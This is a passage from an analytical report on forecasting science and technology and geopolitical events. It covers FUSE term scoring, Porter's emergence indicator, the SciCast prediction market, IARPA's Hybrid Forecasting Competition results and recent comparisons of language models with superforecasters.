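$$G = \left(1 - \frac{r}{f}\right)\left(1 - \frac{1}{f}\right)$$

Here $r$ is a weighted average of the number of papers per year containing the term up to 2003, $f$ is the same average up to the forecast year, and $G$ is zero if $f$ is below 1 or below $r$. A term whose average rises from 2 papers a year to 10 scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. By 2007, "microRNA" had reached 0.905 and "rewiring" only 0.145. The counts came only from *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, so a technique that spread through engineering journals or Chinese factories without appearing in those three would have counted as a failure.

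For 2007, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation, and the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.43. With metadata alone, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.34, so the full text did help. But as with protests, much of what could be predicted was the continuation of existing trends. When the team tested groups of features separately for 2006, trends in simple counts of papers, authors and venues reached a correlation of 0.29, about the same as the best text-based group, at 0.30.

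Even these modest figures somewhat overstate how well the system could forecast. McKeown and colleagues trained it on some terms and tested it on others over the same years, so it had already learned which kinds of term did well between 2003 and 2007. A forecaster working in 2003 could have learned only from earlier periods. Nor could anyone have drawn up the list of terms in 2003, because it came from papers published as late as 2007, with rare terms removed.

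### An indicator anyone can calculate

The FUSE teams worked with data that few analysts could get. Porter and colleagues, mostly at Georgia Tech and the company Search Technology, built a simpler indicator that needs only titles and abstracts from an ordinary database search. Their standard window is ten years, split into a three-year base period and a seven-year active period. Carley, Newman and colleagues (2018), in *An indicator of technical emergence*, take four criteria from FUSE (novelty, persistence, community and growth) and turn them into tests that a term must pass:

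- It appears in at least seven records and in at least three different years.
- It appears in fewer than 15% of the records from the base period.
- Its records from the active period outnumber those from the base period by at least two to one.
- More than one author uses it, and those authors don't all share the same set of papers.

Terms that pass get a score. Let $n_t$ be the number of records containing the term in year $t$ of the active period, and $N_t$ the number of all records in the search for that year. The score is $2A + R + M$, where

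$$A = \frac{n_5+n_6+n_7}{\sqrt{N_5}+\sqrt{N_6}+\sqrt{N_7}} - \frac{n_1+n_2+n_3}{\sqrt{N_1}+\sqrt{N_2}+\sqrt{N_3}}$$

$$R = 10\left(\frac{n_6+n_7}{\sqrt{N_6}+\sqrt{N_7}} - \frac{n_4+n_5}{\sqrt{N_4}+\sqrt{N_5}}\right)$$

$$M = \frac{10}{3}\left(\frac{n_7}{\sqrt{N_7}} - \frac{n_4}{\sqrt{N_4}}\right)$$

$A$ compares the end of the active period with its start, $R$ compares the last two years with the two before, and $M$ is the slope over the last three years. (Porter and colleagues print $M$ with ambiguous brackets. This version divides the whole change by the time elapsed, as a slope requires.)

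Suppose a field produces 100 papers every year, so each square root is 10. A term appears twice in the base period and then in 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 papers in successive years, by several unconnected authors. It passes all the tests. $A$ is 18/30 − 3/30 = 0.5, $R$ is 10 × (14/20 − 6/20) = 4, and $M$ is 10 × (0.8 − 0.2)/3 = 2. The score is 1 + 4 + 2 = 7, far above the threshold of 1.77. A term that appeared in three papers every year would score zero.

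Six of the seven points come from the last four years, because the factors of ten in $R$ and $M$ far outweigh the doubling of $A$. Because of the square roots, a term can also score well just by keeping up with a fast-growing field. If a field grows from 100 papers a year to 400 and a term grows from 4 papers to 16, the term's share stays at 4%, but $n/\sqrt{N}$ doubles from 0.4 to 0.8.

An analyst can then see who is using the emerging terms. An author, organization or country gets the square root of a term's score for each of its papers that uses the term. An author with one paper using a term that scores 4, two using a term that scores 3 and four using a term that scores 2 gets 2 + 3.46 + 5.66, or about 11.1. Porter and colleagues trust these totals more than the lists of terms, which change with small decisions about how to merge similar phrases. The lists also include some odd terms,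 such as "novel approach" in the top ten for non-linear programming and "electron microscopy", a technique from the 1930s, in the top ten for dye-sensitized solar cells.

### What the backtests show

Porter and colleagues checked whether high-scoring terms were still prominent three years later. The table gives the average number of records per term in the last three years of the scoring window and in the three years after. The growth figures are calculated from their averages.

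| Field | Score above 2 | Growth | Score below 0 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big data | 120.9 → 208.7 | 1.73× | 10.7 → 16.0 | 1.50× |
| Dye-sensitized solar cells | 48.2 → 149.7 | 3.11× | 14.5 → 37.1 | 2.56× |
| Non-linear programming | 13.8 → 15.8 | 1.14× | 3.48 → 4.65 | 1.34× |

Porter and colleagues emphasize the later averages, such as 208.7 records for high-scoring terms in big data against 16.0 for low-scoring ones. That is a thirteenfold gap, but the high-scoring terms were already eleven times as common three years earlier, so a forecast that popular terms stay popular would have captured nearly all of it. In non-linear programming, the low-scoring terms grew faster. Terms picked for a recent surge would tend to fall back, however, so continued growth is some evidence for the indicator. Liu and Porter (2020), in *A 3-dimensional analysis for evaluating technology emergence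 indicators*, likewise find that emerging terms largely persist, but the popularity forecast would predict that too.

Backtests can cover many more cases than live tests. Columbia could score thousands of terms at once, while EMBERS had 13 surprising episodes in a year and a half. But in a backtest the researchers can see the answers. Porter and colleagues tried several formulas, settled on the fifth, and chose the threshold after looking at results from the same datasets. That is acceptable in exploratory work, which is how they describe it, but the formula's performance on a field they had never seen would be stronger evidence.

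A deeper problem is that these tests count further writing about a topic as the outcome. Porter and colleagues concede that they, like FUSE, are "probably tracking prominence rather than emergence". FUSE researchers used cold fusion as a counterexample because it attracted a burst of attention that didn't last. Persistence tests can screen out such bursts, but they can't detect a capability that a rival government or a secretive company develops without publishing, which is the kind of surprise an intelligence agency most wants to avoid. Carley and colleagues also say the indicator is poorly suited to spotting a concept within months of its introduction, and that a panel of experts might notice it sooner.

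### ForeST and its public market

ForeST, which ran from June 2013 to June 2015, dealt with the problem of hindsight by asking about the future. IARPA's *ForeST* lists BAE Systems, George Mason University and SRI as the program's main contractors. The plan was to draw many of the questions from indicators in papers and patents, and to have a crowd answer them on SciCast, a public prediction market.

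SciCast grew out of DAGGRE, George Mason's entry in the ACE tournament. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013) describes plans to grow from about 100 open questions and 300 users a month to 1,000 questions and 3,000 users. Most users played for points. At launch, SciCast put the chance that Amazon would use drones for commercial deliveries by the end of 2017 at slightly over 50%, according to George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts on science and technology events and innovations* (2014).

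An ordinary market needs a buyer and a seller, and on an obscure question about antennas there may be only one person who cares. SciCast used an automated market maker that would trade with anyone. Under its logarithmic market scoring rule, which Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015), in *SciCast*, set out, a trader who moves the probability of an outcome from $p$ to $x$ receives

$$b \ln\frac{x}{p}$$

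if that outcome occurs, where $b$ sets the size of the stakes. Moving an event from 50% to 80% gains $b \ln 1.6$ if it happens. If it doesn't, the probability of "no" has gone from 50% to 20%, and the trader loses $b \ln 2.5$. With $b = 100$, that is a gain of 47 points or a loss of 92.

The rule gives traders the highest expected gain when they report what they believe. If the market is at 50%, a trader who believes the chance is 70% expects to gain 8.2 points by moving it to 70%, but only 5.4 by moving it to 80%. The rule also limits the sponsor's losses. Each trade is scored on the change from the previous probability, so traders' combined gains and losses equal those of a single trade from the first probability to the last. On a yes/no question that starts at 50%, the market maker can lose at most $b \ln 2$, or 69 points here.

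SciCast also let users link questions, an idea from Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003). Science 2.0's *SciCast wants to crowdsource forecasting the future* gives the example of a new solar cell whose success depends on the price of a key material. Suppose traders estimate a 60% chance of success if the material is cheap and 20% if it is expensive, and consider the two prices equally likely. The overall chance is then 40%. If the price turns out to be low, the forecast automatically rises to 60%. A trader whose bet applied only if the material was cheap neither gains nor loses if it is expensive.

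Linking questions makes the computation difficult, because 800 yes/no questions have $2^{800}$ possible combinations of answers, a number with 241 digits. SciCast's software stored only the links that people used and calculated the rest from them. The links are close to the conditional forecasts that Matheny later wanted at the National Security Council, but they capture only correlation. If solar cells do better when the material is cheap, an economic boom may be causing both, so subsidizing the material might not have the same effect.

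### How large and how accurate

IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* gives both targets and results for SciCast's size. The targets were about 1,000 events a year and 10,000 experts, and the reported results were more than 700 questions and more than 10,000 scientists and engineers. Laskey and colleagues counted over 10,000 users and about 800 questions in January 2015, so the program met its target for people but probably missed its target for questions. Registration was open to the public, so some of the participants IARPA counted may not have been scientists or engineers.

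Laskey and colleagues report about 200 forecasts a day, which works out at one per question every four days but only one per user every seven weeks, so most of the 10,000 users can't have been very active. Small payments for participating produced dramatic spikes in activity, while badges and thank-you notes did little. From November 2014, the team tried paying for accuracy instead, offering $2,250 in Amazon credit to each of the top 15 forecasters and $225 to each of the next 135.

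According to IARPA's sheet, independent testing found SciCast more accurate than current benchmarks by "up to 40%". The sheet does not name the benchmarks, though it mentions comparisons with methods used in universities, industry and the intelligence agencies. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing the benchmarks. If the benchmark were assigning 50% to each of two outcomes, which gives a Brier score of 0.5, a 40% improvement would lower the score to 0.3. A forecaster could get that score by always assigning a probability of about 61% to the outcome that occurred. A 40% gain over a well-run poll of experts would be remarkable. "Up to" also suggests that the figure comes from the best of several comparisons, so the typical gain was presumably smaller.

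ForeST's live test could score only questions that were settled before the program ended, and the drone question still had two and a half years left to run. Many of the shorter questions concerned product details, such as whether a new version of Windows would include gesture control. Forecasting those well is little evidence that people can forecast weapons or pathogens ten years away. SciCast lost its main IARPA funding and was on hiatus in January 2016, according to Wikipedia's entry *SciCast*.

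### What officials wanted, and what came next

Two months later, IARPA received the interviews it had commissioned at 11 federal offices, including the CIA and the National Institutes of Health. Sylak-Glassman and colleagues found that officials inside and outside the intelligence agencies distrusted automated tools and wanted a person to interpret any output before it reached a decision-maker. They needed help keeping track of what already existed more than they needed forecasts. Some technologies were developing faster than analysts could follow, and the volume of information overwhelmed them. This fits poorly with a program built around prediction, but FUSE's software could still be useful, because it helps to have a tool that finds and groups the papers in a growing field even if its forecasts are mediocre.

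Porter and colleagues report that Copernicus went to a company called Meta (unrelated to Facebook's owner at the time), which became part of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organization. They wondered how Meta would give users access to text that publishers own. IARPA had removed this obstacle for its teams by supplying the data.

Later researchers have studied outcomes closer to practical use. McFarland, Ren and their coauthors (2020) followed more than 450,000 new concepts from research papers into patents and clinical trials. A clinical trial is better evidence that an idea works than another paper is, but trials cover only medicine, and companies can patent things they never build.

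By 2026, the task had expanded from ranking terms to predicting the research itself. In *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026), AI systems receive the scientific record up to a fixed date and must predict which researchers will work together, which earlier papers they will build on, what they will contribute and how much impact their work will have. The benchmark contains 98,000 recent papers related to AI. This is again a backtest, but with a new risk that a language model trained after the cutoff may reproduce answers from its training data instead of predicting them.

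Collecting forecasts, as SciCast did, has become far cheaper. Several AI models now match top human forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. An agency could therefore get probabilities for 700 technology questions without recruiting 10,000 people, but it would still have to wait for the long-range questions to resolve to know how accurate those probabilities were.

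## A randomized trial of human and machine forecasts: the Hybrid Forecasting Competition

While OSI tested software and SciCast tested a crowd, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC) tested combinations of the two. IARPA randomly assigned the forecasters, which makes it easier to separate a tool's effect from the skill of the people using it.

Statistical models process large amounts of data consistently but have little relevant data when an event is rare or circumstances have just changed. People can reason about unprecedented events but can't keep up with hundreds of questions. Program manager Seth Goldstein expected a combination of the two to beat either alone and to cover more questions, according to ExecutiveBiz.

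IARPA hired teams led by HRL Laboratories, Raytheon BBN Technologies and the University of Southern California (USC). The program had two seasons and randomly assigned forecasters to teams at the start of each, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, by members of the USC team. By February 2020 only USC and BBN remained, according to USC Viterbi's *It’s Not Magic, It’s Science* (2020). Raytheon (2018) said BBN's system provided search aids, automatic alerts and tools for sharing the machine's reasoning, and gave extra weight to people with good records. BBN does not appear to have published accuracy results, so the public evidence comes almost entirely from USC's system, SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events).

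### The first trial

The first season ran from March to September 2018. In *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, Beger and Ward (2018) analyzed almost 49,000 forecasts on 156 questions. They had built SAGE's forecasting software, and they called its results disappointing. The average Brier score was 0.32 for volunteers, 0.39 for the software, and 0.43 for workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

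The software did better than the hired workers only because the two were scored on different sets of questions. The software could forecast only about a third of the questions, those with a matching data series. On those questions the workers scored 0.38 to 0.39, level with the software.

The team planned to compare people who saw no aids, people who saw a chart of past data, and people who saw both a chart and a model's forecast. Volunteers were less active than expected, so the organizers added hired workers partway through, but put none in the chart-only group. Seeing a chart was associated with slightly better forecasts, and seeing a model's forecast with slightly worse ones, though these factors explained only about 1% of the variation in scores.

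Chart-only volunteers did best of all, but the charts can't explain all of their lead, because these volunteers also beat the others on questions that had no chart. They even had the best score on a question about Iraqi oil production for which the chart showed the wrong figures.

### The second trial

The second season, from April to November 2019, had 398 questions, such as what gasoline would cost in Nairobi that November. This time all the forecasters came from Mechanical Turk. They earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts, and the most accurate won prizes of $50 to $200. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes the design and results.

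The control group of 538 people used a separate platform, which the test and evaluation team ran, with no charts or model forecasts. Another 547 people used SAGE, which randomly assigned them to three groups:

- The data-only group (190 people) saw news articles and, where possible, a chart of past values.
- The data-and-model group (158 people) also saw a model's forecast.
- The adjustable-model group (199 people) could change the model and the range of data it used, or enter their own average and spread for SAGE to convert into probabilities.

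Charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 questions, so on most questions the three groups saw much the same information.

IARPA's rules required the models to run automatically, without manual tuning, and the team sometimes had only a few hours to prepare for a new data source. SAGE's standard model, ARIMA, predicts the next value in a series from recent values and its own recent errors. Exponential smoothing predicts it from past values, giving more weight to recent ones. The best of 28 candidates averaged the two methods' forecasts and clearly beat a neural network.

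A model of this kind produces a range of likely values, which the software converts into probabilities for the possible answers. If the forecast for gasoline is a bell curve centered on 110 shillings a liter, with a standard deviation of 5, the probabilities are 16% for a price below 105, 68% for one between 105 and 115, and 16% for anything higher.

### How SAGE combined the forecasts

SAGE's aggregation method worked in four steps:

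1. It kept the most recent 40% of forecasts on each question and gave the older ones among them less weight.
2. It gave more weight to people with good records, people who updated often in small steps, and people who wrote longer explanations with more sources and numbers.
3. It corrected for over- and underconfidence. Individuals tend to be overconfident, so it moved their forecasts toward the middle. Averages tend to be underconfident, so it could move the combined forecast toward 0% or 100%.
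4. It added the model's forecast, which counted as much as eight average forecasters on time-series questions and four on others.

Averages are underconfident because people hold different pieces of evidence. If ten people each have a separate reason to put an event at 70%, their evidence together supports a higher figure, but the average is still 70%. One common correction replaces the average $p$ with

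$$\frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

where $a$ is greater than 1. With $a = 1.5$, 70% becomes 78%. SAGE's best method used this kind of correction sparingly. It made combined forecasts less extreme at the start of the season and only slightly more extreme by the end.

The last step gave models the most influence on questions with few human forecasters. On a time-series question, the model had 8/10 of the weight when there were two average forecasters and 8/80, or a tenth, when there were 72.

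### Where the 10% gain came from

SAGE's best official method had a Brier score of 0.3065, compared with 0.3398 for the best control method. The difference of 0.0333 is 9.8% of the control score, which is evidently the source of the "10 percent increase in accuracy over baseline" on IARPA's program page, *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*. On a yes/no question, the improvement is like always giving 61% instead of 59% to the outcome that occurred. Both scores probably make the methods look slightly better than they are, because each is from the best of several methods, picked after the results were in.

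Benjamin and colleagues reran the season with SAGE's components added one at a time:

| Method | Gain over control | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE's aggregation rule, control forecasters only | 0.010 | 31% |
| Same rule, control and SAGE forecasters | 0.032 | 97% |
| Same rule, both groups, plus models | 0.0333 | 100% |

The first 31% of the gain required no forecasting models, because the control platform could have used the same rule for combining human forecasts. Adding models at the end supplied only about 3%. Any large benefit from machines must therefore have come from the middle step, which brought in SAGE's forecasters and accounts for the remaining two-thirds.

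That step changed several things at once. It doubled the crowd from 538 to 1,085, because SAGE's best method used both groups' forecasts. Of the people it added, 357 could see model forecasts on some questions and 190 could not. SAGE users also had charts, a news search tool and, in some cases, training. The control group had made about 200 forecasts per question, so doubling the crowd should have removed only a little more random error. SAGE's tools may therefore well have helped. But isolating the effect of the model forecasts would require two separate crowds of equal size and the same aggregation rule, with model forecasts shown to only one crowd.

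The random assignment within SAGE comes closer to that. On questions for which the strongest model was available, Benjamin and colleagues found that the combined forecasts of people who could see model forecasts had Brier scores 6% better than those of people who could not. Adding a model during aggregation improved scores by another 2–3%. None of these effects was statistically significant on its own, so the best evidence that machines helped is encouraging but weak.

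On its page, IARPA also describes the result as beating the "state of the art" for human-only systems, which overstates the strength of a baseline made up of hired workers. In the first trial, among people who saw no aids, volunteers scored 0.28 and hired workers 0.39 on the questions that the software could forecast. That gap is three times the gain from SAGE. Recruiting better forecasters might have achieved more than the hybrid system did, and the second trial can't show how much SAGE would have helped a stronger crowd.

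### Who benefited from seeing a model

To compare individuals fairly, Benjamin and colleagues rescaled the scores on each question to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with lower scores still better.

| Group | Mean | Median | 25th percentile | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 | 0.958 |
| Data only | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 | 0.987 |
| Data and model | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 | 1.143 |
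| Adjustable model | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 | 0.989 |

The typical SAGE user did no better than the typical control user, and slightly worse on these figures. The two groups with model forecasts outperformed the control group only among the better scores. On questions with charts, skilled forecasters who saw the model's forecasts scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 for skilled forecasters in the control group. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that people need enough expertise to know when to use a model's forecast.

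That is plausible, but the data-and-model group also had the widest spread of scores. Its good scores were better than other groups', and its bad scores were presumably worse. If "skilled" just means people who scored well in this trial, some of them may have been lucky that the model was right when they followed it. A more convincing test would identify skilled forecasters by their scores in an earlier season and then give half of them the model.

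The adjustable models were included to test a remedy for algorithm aversion, the tendency to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's. Earlier experiments had suggested that people accept an algorithm more easily if they can alter it. SAGE's users rarely adjusted the models. The group that could adjust them had the best average of the three, but it did poorly on the questions with charts, so its lead must have come from questions where it had no model to adjust.

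Training had a clearer effect. Some users took a half-hour cartoon course on probability, how the models worked and how far to trust them, while others read popular articles about forecasting. The trained group was more accurate by 0.56 standard deviations, and an animated version of the course worked better than a static one. The course taught probability and the use of models together, so it is unclear from this result which lessons mattered.

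### Disagreement and scarcity

On 153 questions that all the models could forecast, the two main models beat a simple average of human forecasts but did slightly worse than the best weighted combination of forecasts from the data-only group. The correlation between people's scores and the models' scores was only 0.3, so they often did badly on different questions.

The arithmetic of the Brier score explains why such differences are useful. If two forecasts of a yes/no event are $f_1$ and $f_2$, then

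$$\text{Brier of the average} = \text{average of the Briers} - \frac{(f_1-f_2)^2}{2}$$

Suppose a crowd gives an event a 60% chance and a model gives it 80%. If the event happens, the two forecasts score 0.32 and 0.08, an average of 0.20, while their average forecast of 70% scores 0.18. If it doesn't happen, the two scores average 1.00 and the 70% forecast scores 0.98. Averaging the forecasts improves the score by 0.02 either way. The improvement depends on the square of the disagreement, so with a five-point disagreement it is only about 0.001. Combining forecasts mainly protects against large errors by one side.

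Late in the season, the team trained a model to predict when the time-series forecast would beat the human one. Its accuracy was 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

IARPA also wanted to answer more questions with the same number of people, and planned to double the pace of questions over the program, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches Hybrid Forecasting Competition*. Benjamin and colleagues simulated a shortage of forecasters by removing some at random. Human-only forecasts got worse as the crowd shrank, but including models reduced the decline. Benjamin and colleagues consider this the real advantage of a hybrid system, though they describe its extent as an open hypothesis.

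In another simulation, the team periodically dropped the weakest forecasters and capped the number of forecasts on popular questions. A simple average then used only 38% of the forecasts and no forecasting models, yet its score improved from 0.397 to 0.375.

Benjamin and colleagues attribute most of the models' bad forecasts to data problems. The OECD and OPEC, for instance, revise their past figures, and the team had applied its models to some questions that the data did not suit. They would now choose fewer questions and check the data more carefully. They also warn that the results may not apply to stable settings where analysts can tune a model to one familiar dataset. The payment scheme, which the team did not control, rewarded participants more for staying in the study than for forecasting accurately.

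### The hybrid confirmation tree

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses this trial's public data to test a much simpler way of combining people and machines. A person and a machine each answer yes or no independently. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't.

If each person is right with probability $p_H$, the machine is right with probability $p_M$, and their errors are independent, the chance of a correct decision is

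$$p_Hp_M + p_H^2(1-p_M) + (1-p_H)p_Mp_H$$

The terms cover the three ways to succeed: the first person and the machine are both right, only the first person is right and the second person agrees, or only the machine is right and the second person agrees. If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a three-person majority vote. It also uses an average of 1.38 people per decision, compared with 2.42 for the vote if the third person votes only to break a tie.

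Berger and colleagues applied the tree to 52 yes/no questions from the trial, using 1,055 forecasts by 111 people in the data-only group. The tree beat the three-person vote by about 10 percentage points with 28% fewer human judgments, but the machine alone was more accurate than the tree. People agreed with one another far more than they agreed with the machine, so when the first person was wrong and the machine was right, the second person often made the same mistake as the first.

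This makes the machine look stronger than it did in the original analysis, partly because the comparisons differ. Berger and colleagues chose the model already known to have done best, and compared it with unweighted votes instead of SAGE's weighted combination. They favor keeping people in the process mainly for accountability, since at least one person approves every decision. On these data, that oversight made the forecasts somewhat less accurate.

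### Language models and the best human forecasters

SAGE's best models could only extend a series of numbers. Language models can also search the news and reason about questions that have no data series, which is what people contributed in 2019. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, tests language models on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. As Epoch AI explains, this means the answers can't have leaked into the training data.

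Superforecasters, the most accurate people from forecasting tournaments, still led that benchmark in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model (Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. The Forecasting Research Institute ranked Cassi AI's system first among those that had caught up by July 2026. That system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

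Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024. The objection is fair, though the company has an interest in the comparison. The superforecasters and the newest models have answered none of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust their scores for difficulty. Dominus (2026) raises another problem in *The Copier Line*: entrants receive the current market price with questions drawn from prediction markets. As of August 2026, none of 527 forecasters, human or machine, had reliably beaten that price. Two forecasters who stay close to the market would look equally good on these questions, whatever their ability.

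The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the first problem by running people and bots against each other each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. A year earlier the margin had been 20 points. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot. In 2025, de Neufville argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he writes that he now thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus scores support his view.

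In an experiment with 991 participants, *AI-augmented predictions* found that access to a language model assistant improved forecasting accuracy by 24–28%, with no consistent sign that less skilled people gained more. But a person with an assistant may still be less accurate than the assistant alone. Berger and colleagues also tried their tree on ForecastBench data, with 500 members of the public and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The tree beat a three-person vote by about 4.5 points, but the model did better without the people.

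The best human forecasters may still have something to add to AI forecasts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI, and the arithmetic of Brier scores supports the idea. If two forecasters have the same average Brier score and ever disagree, the average of their forecasts will score better than either. The gain grows with their disagreement, and people and bots who read the same news and see the same market prices may not disagree much. Metaculus could measure the gain in its next season by also scoring the average of the professionals' and the bots' forecasts.
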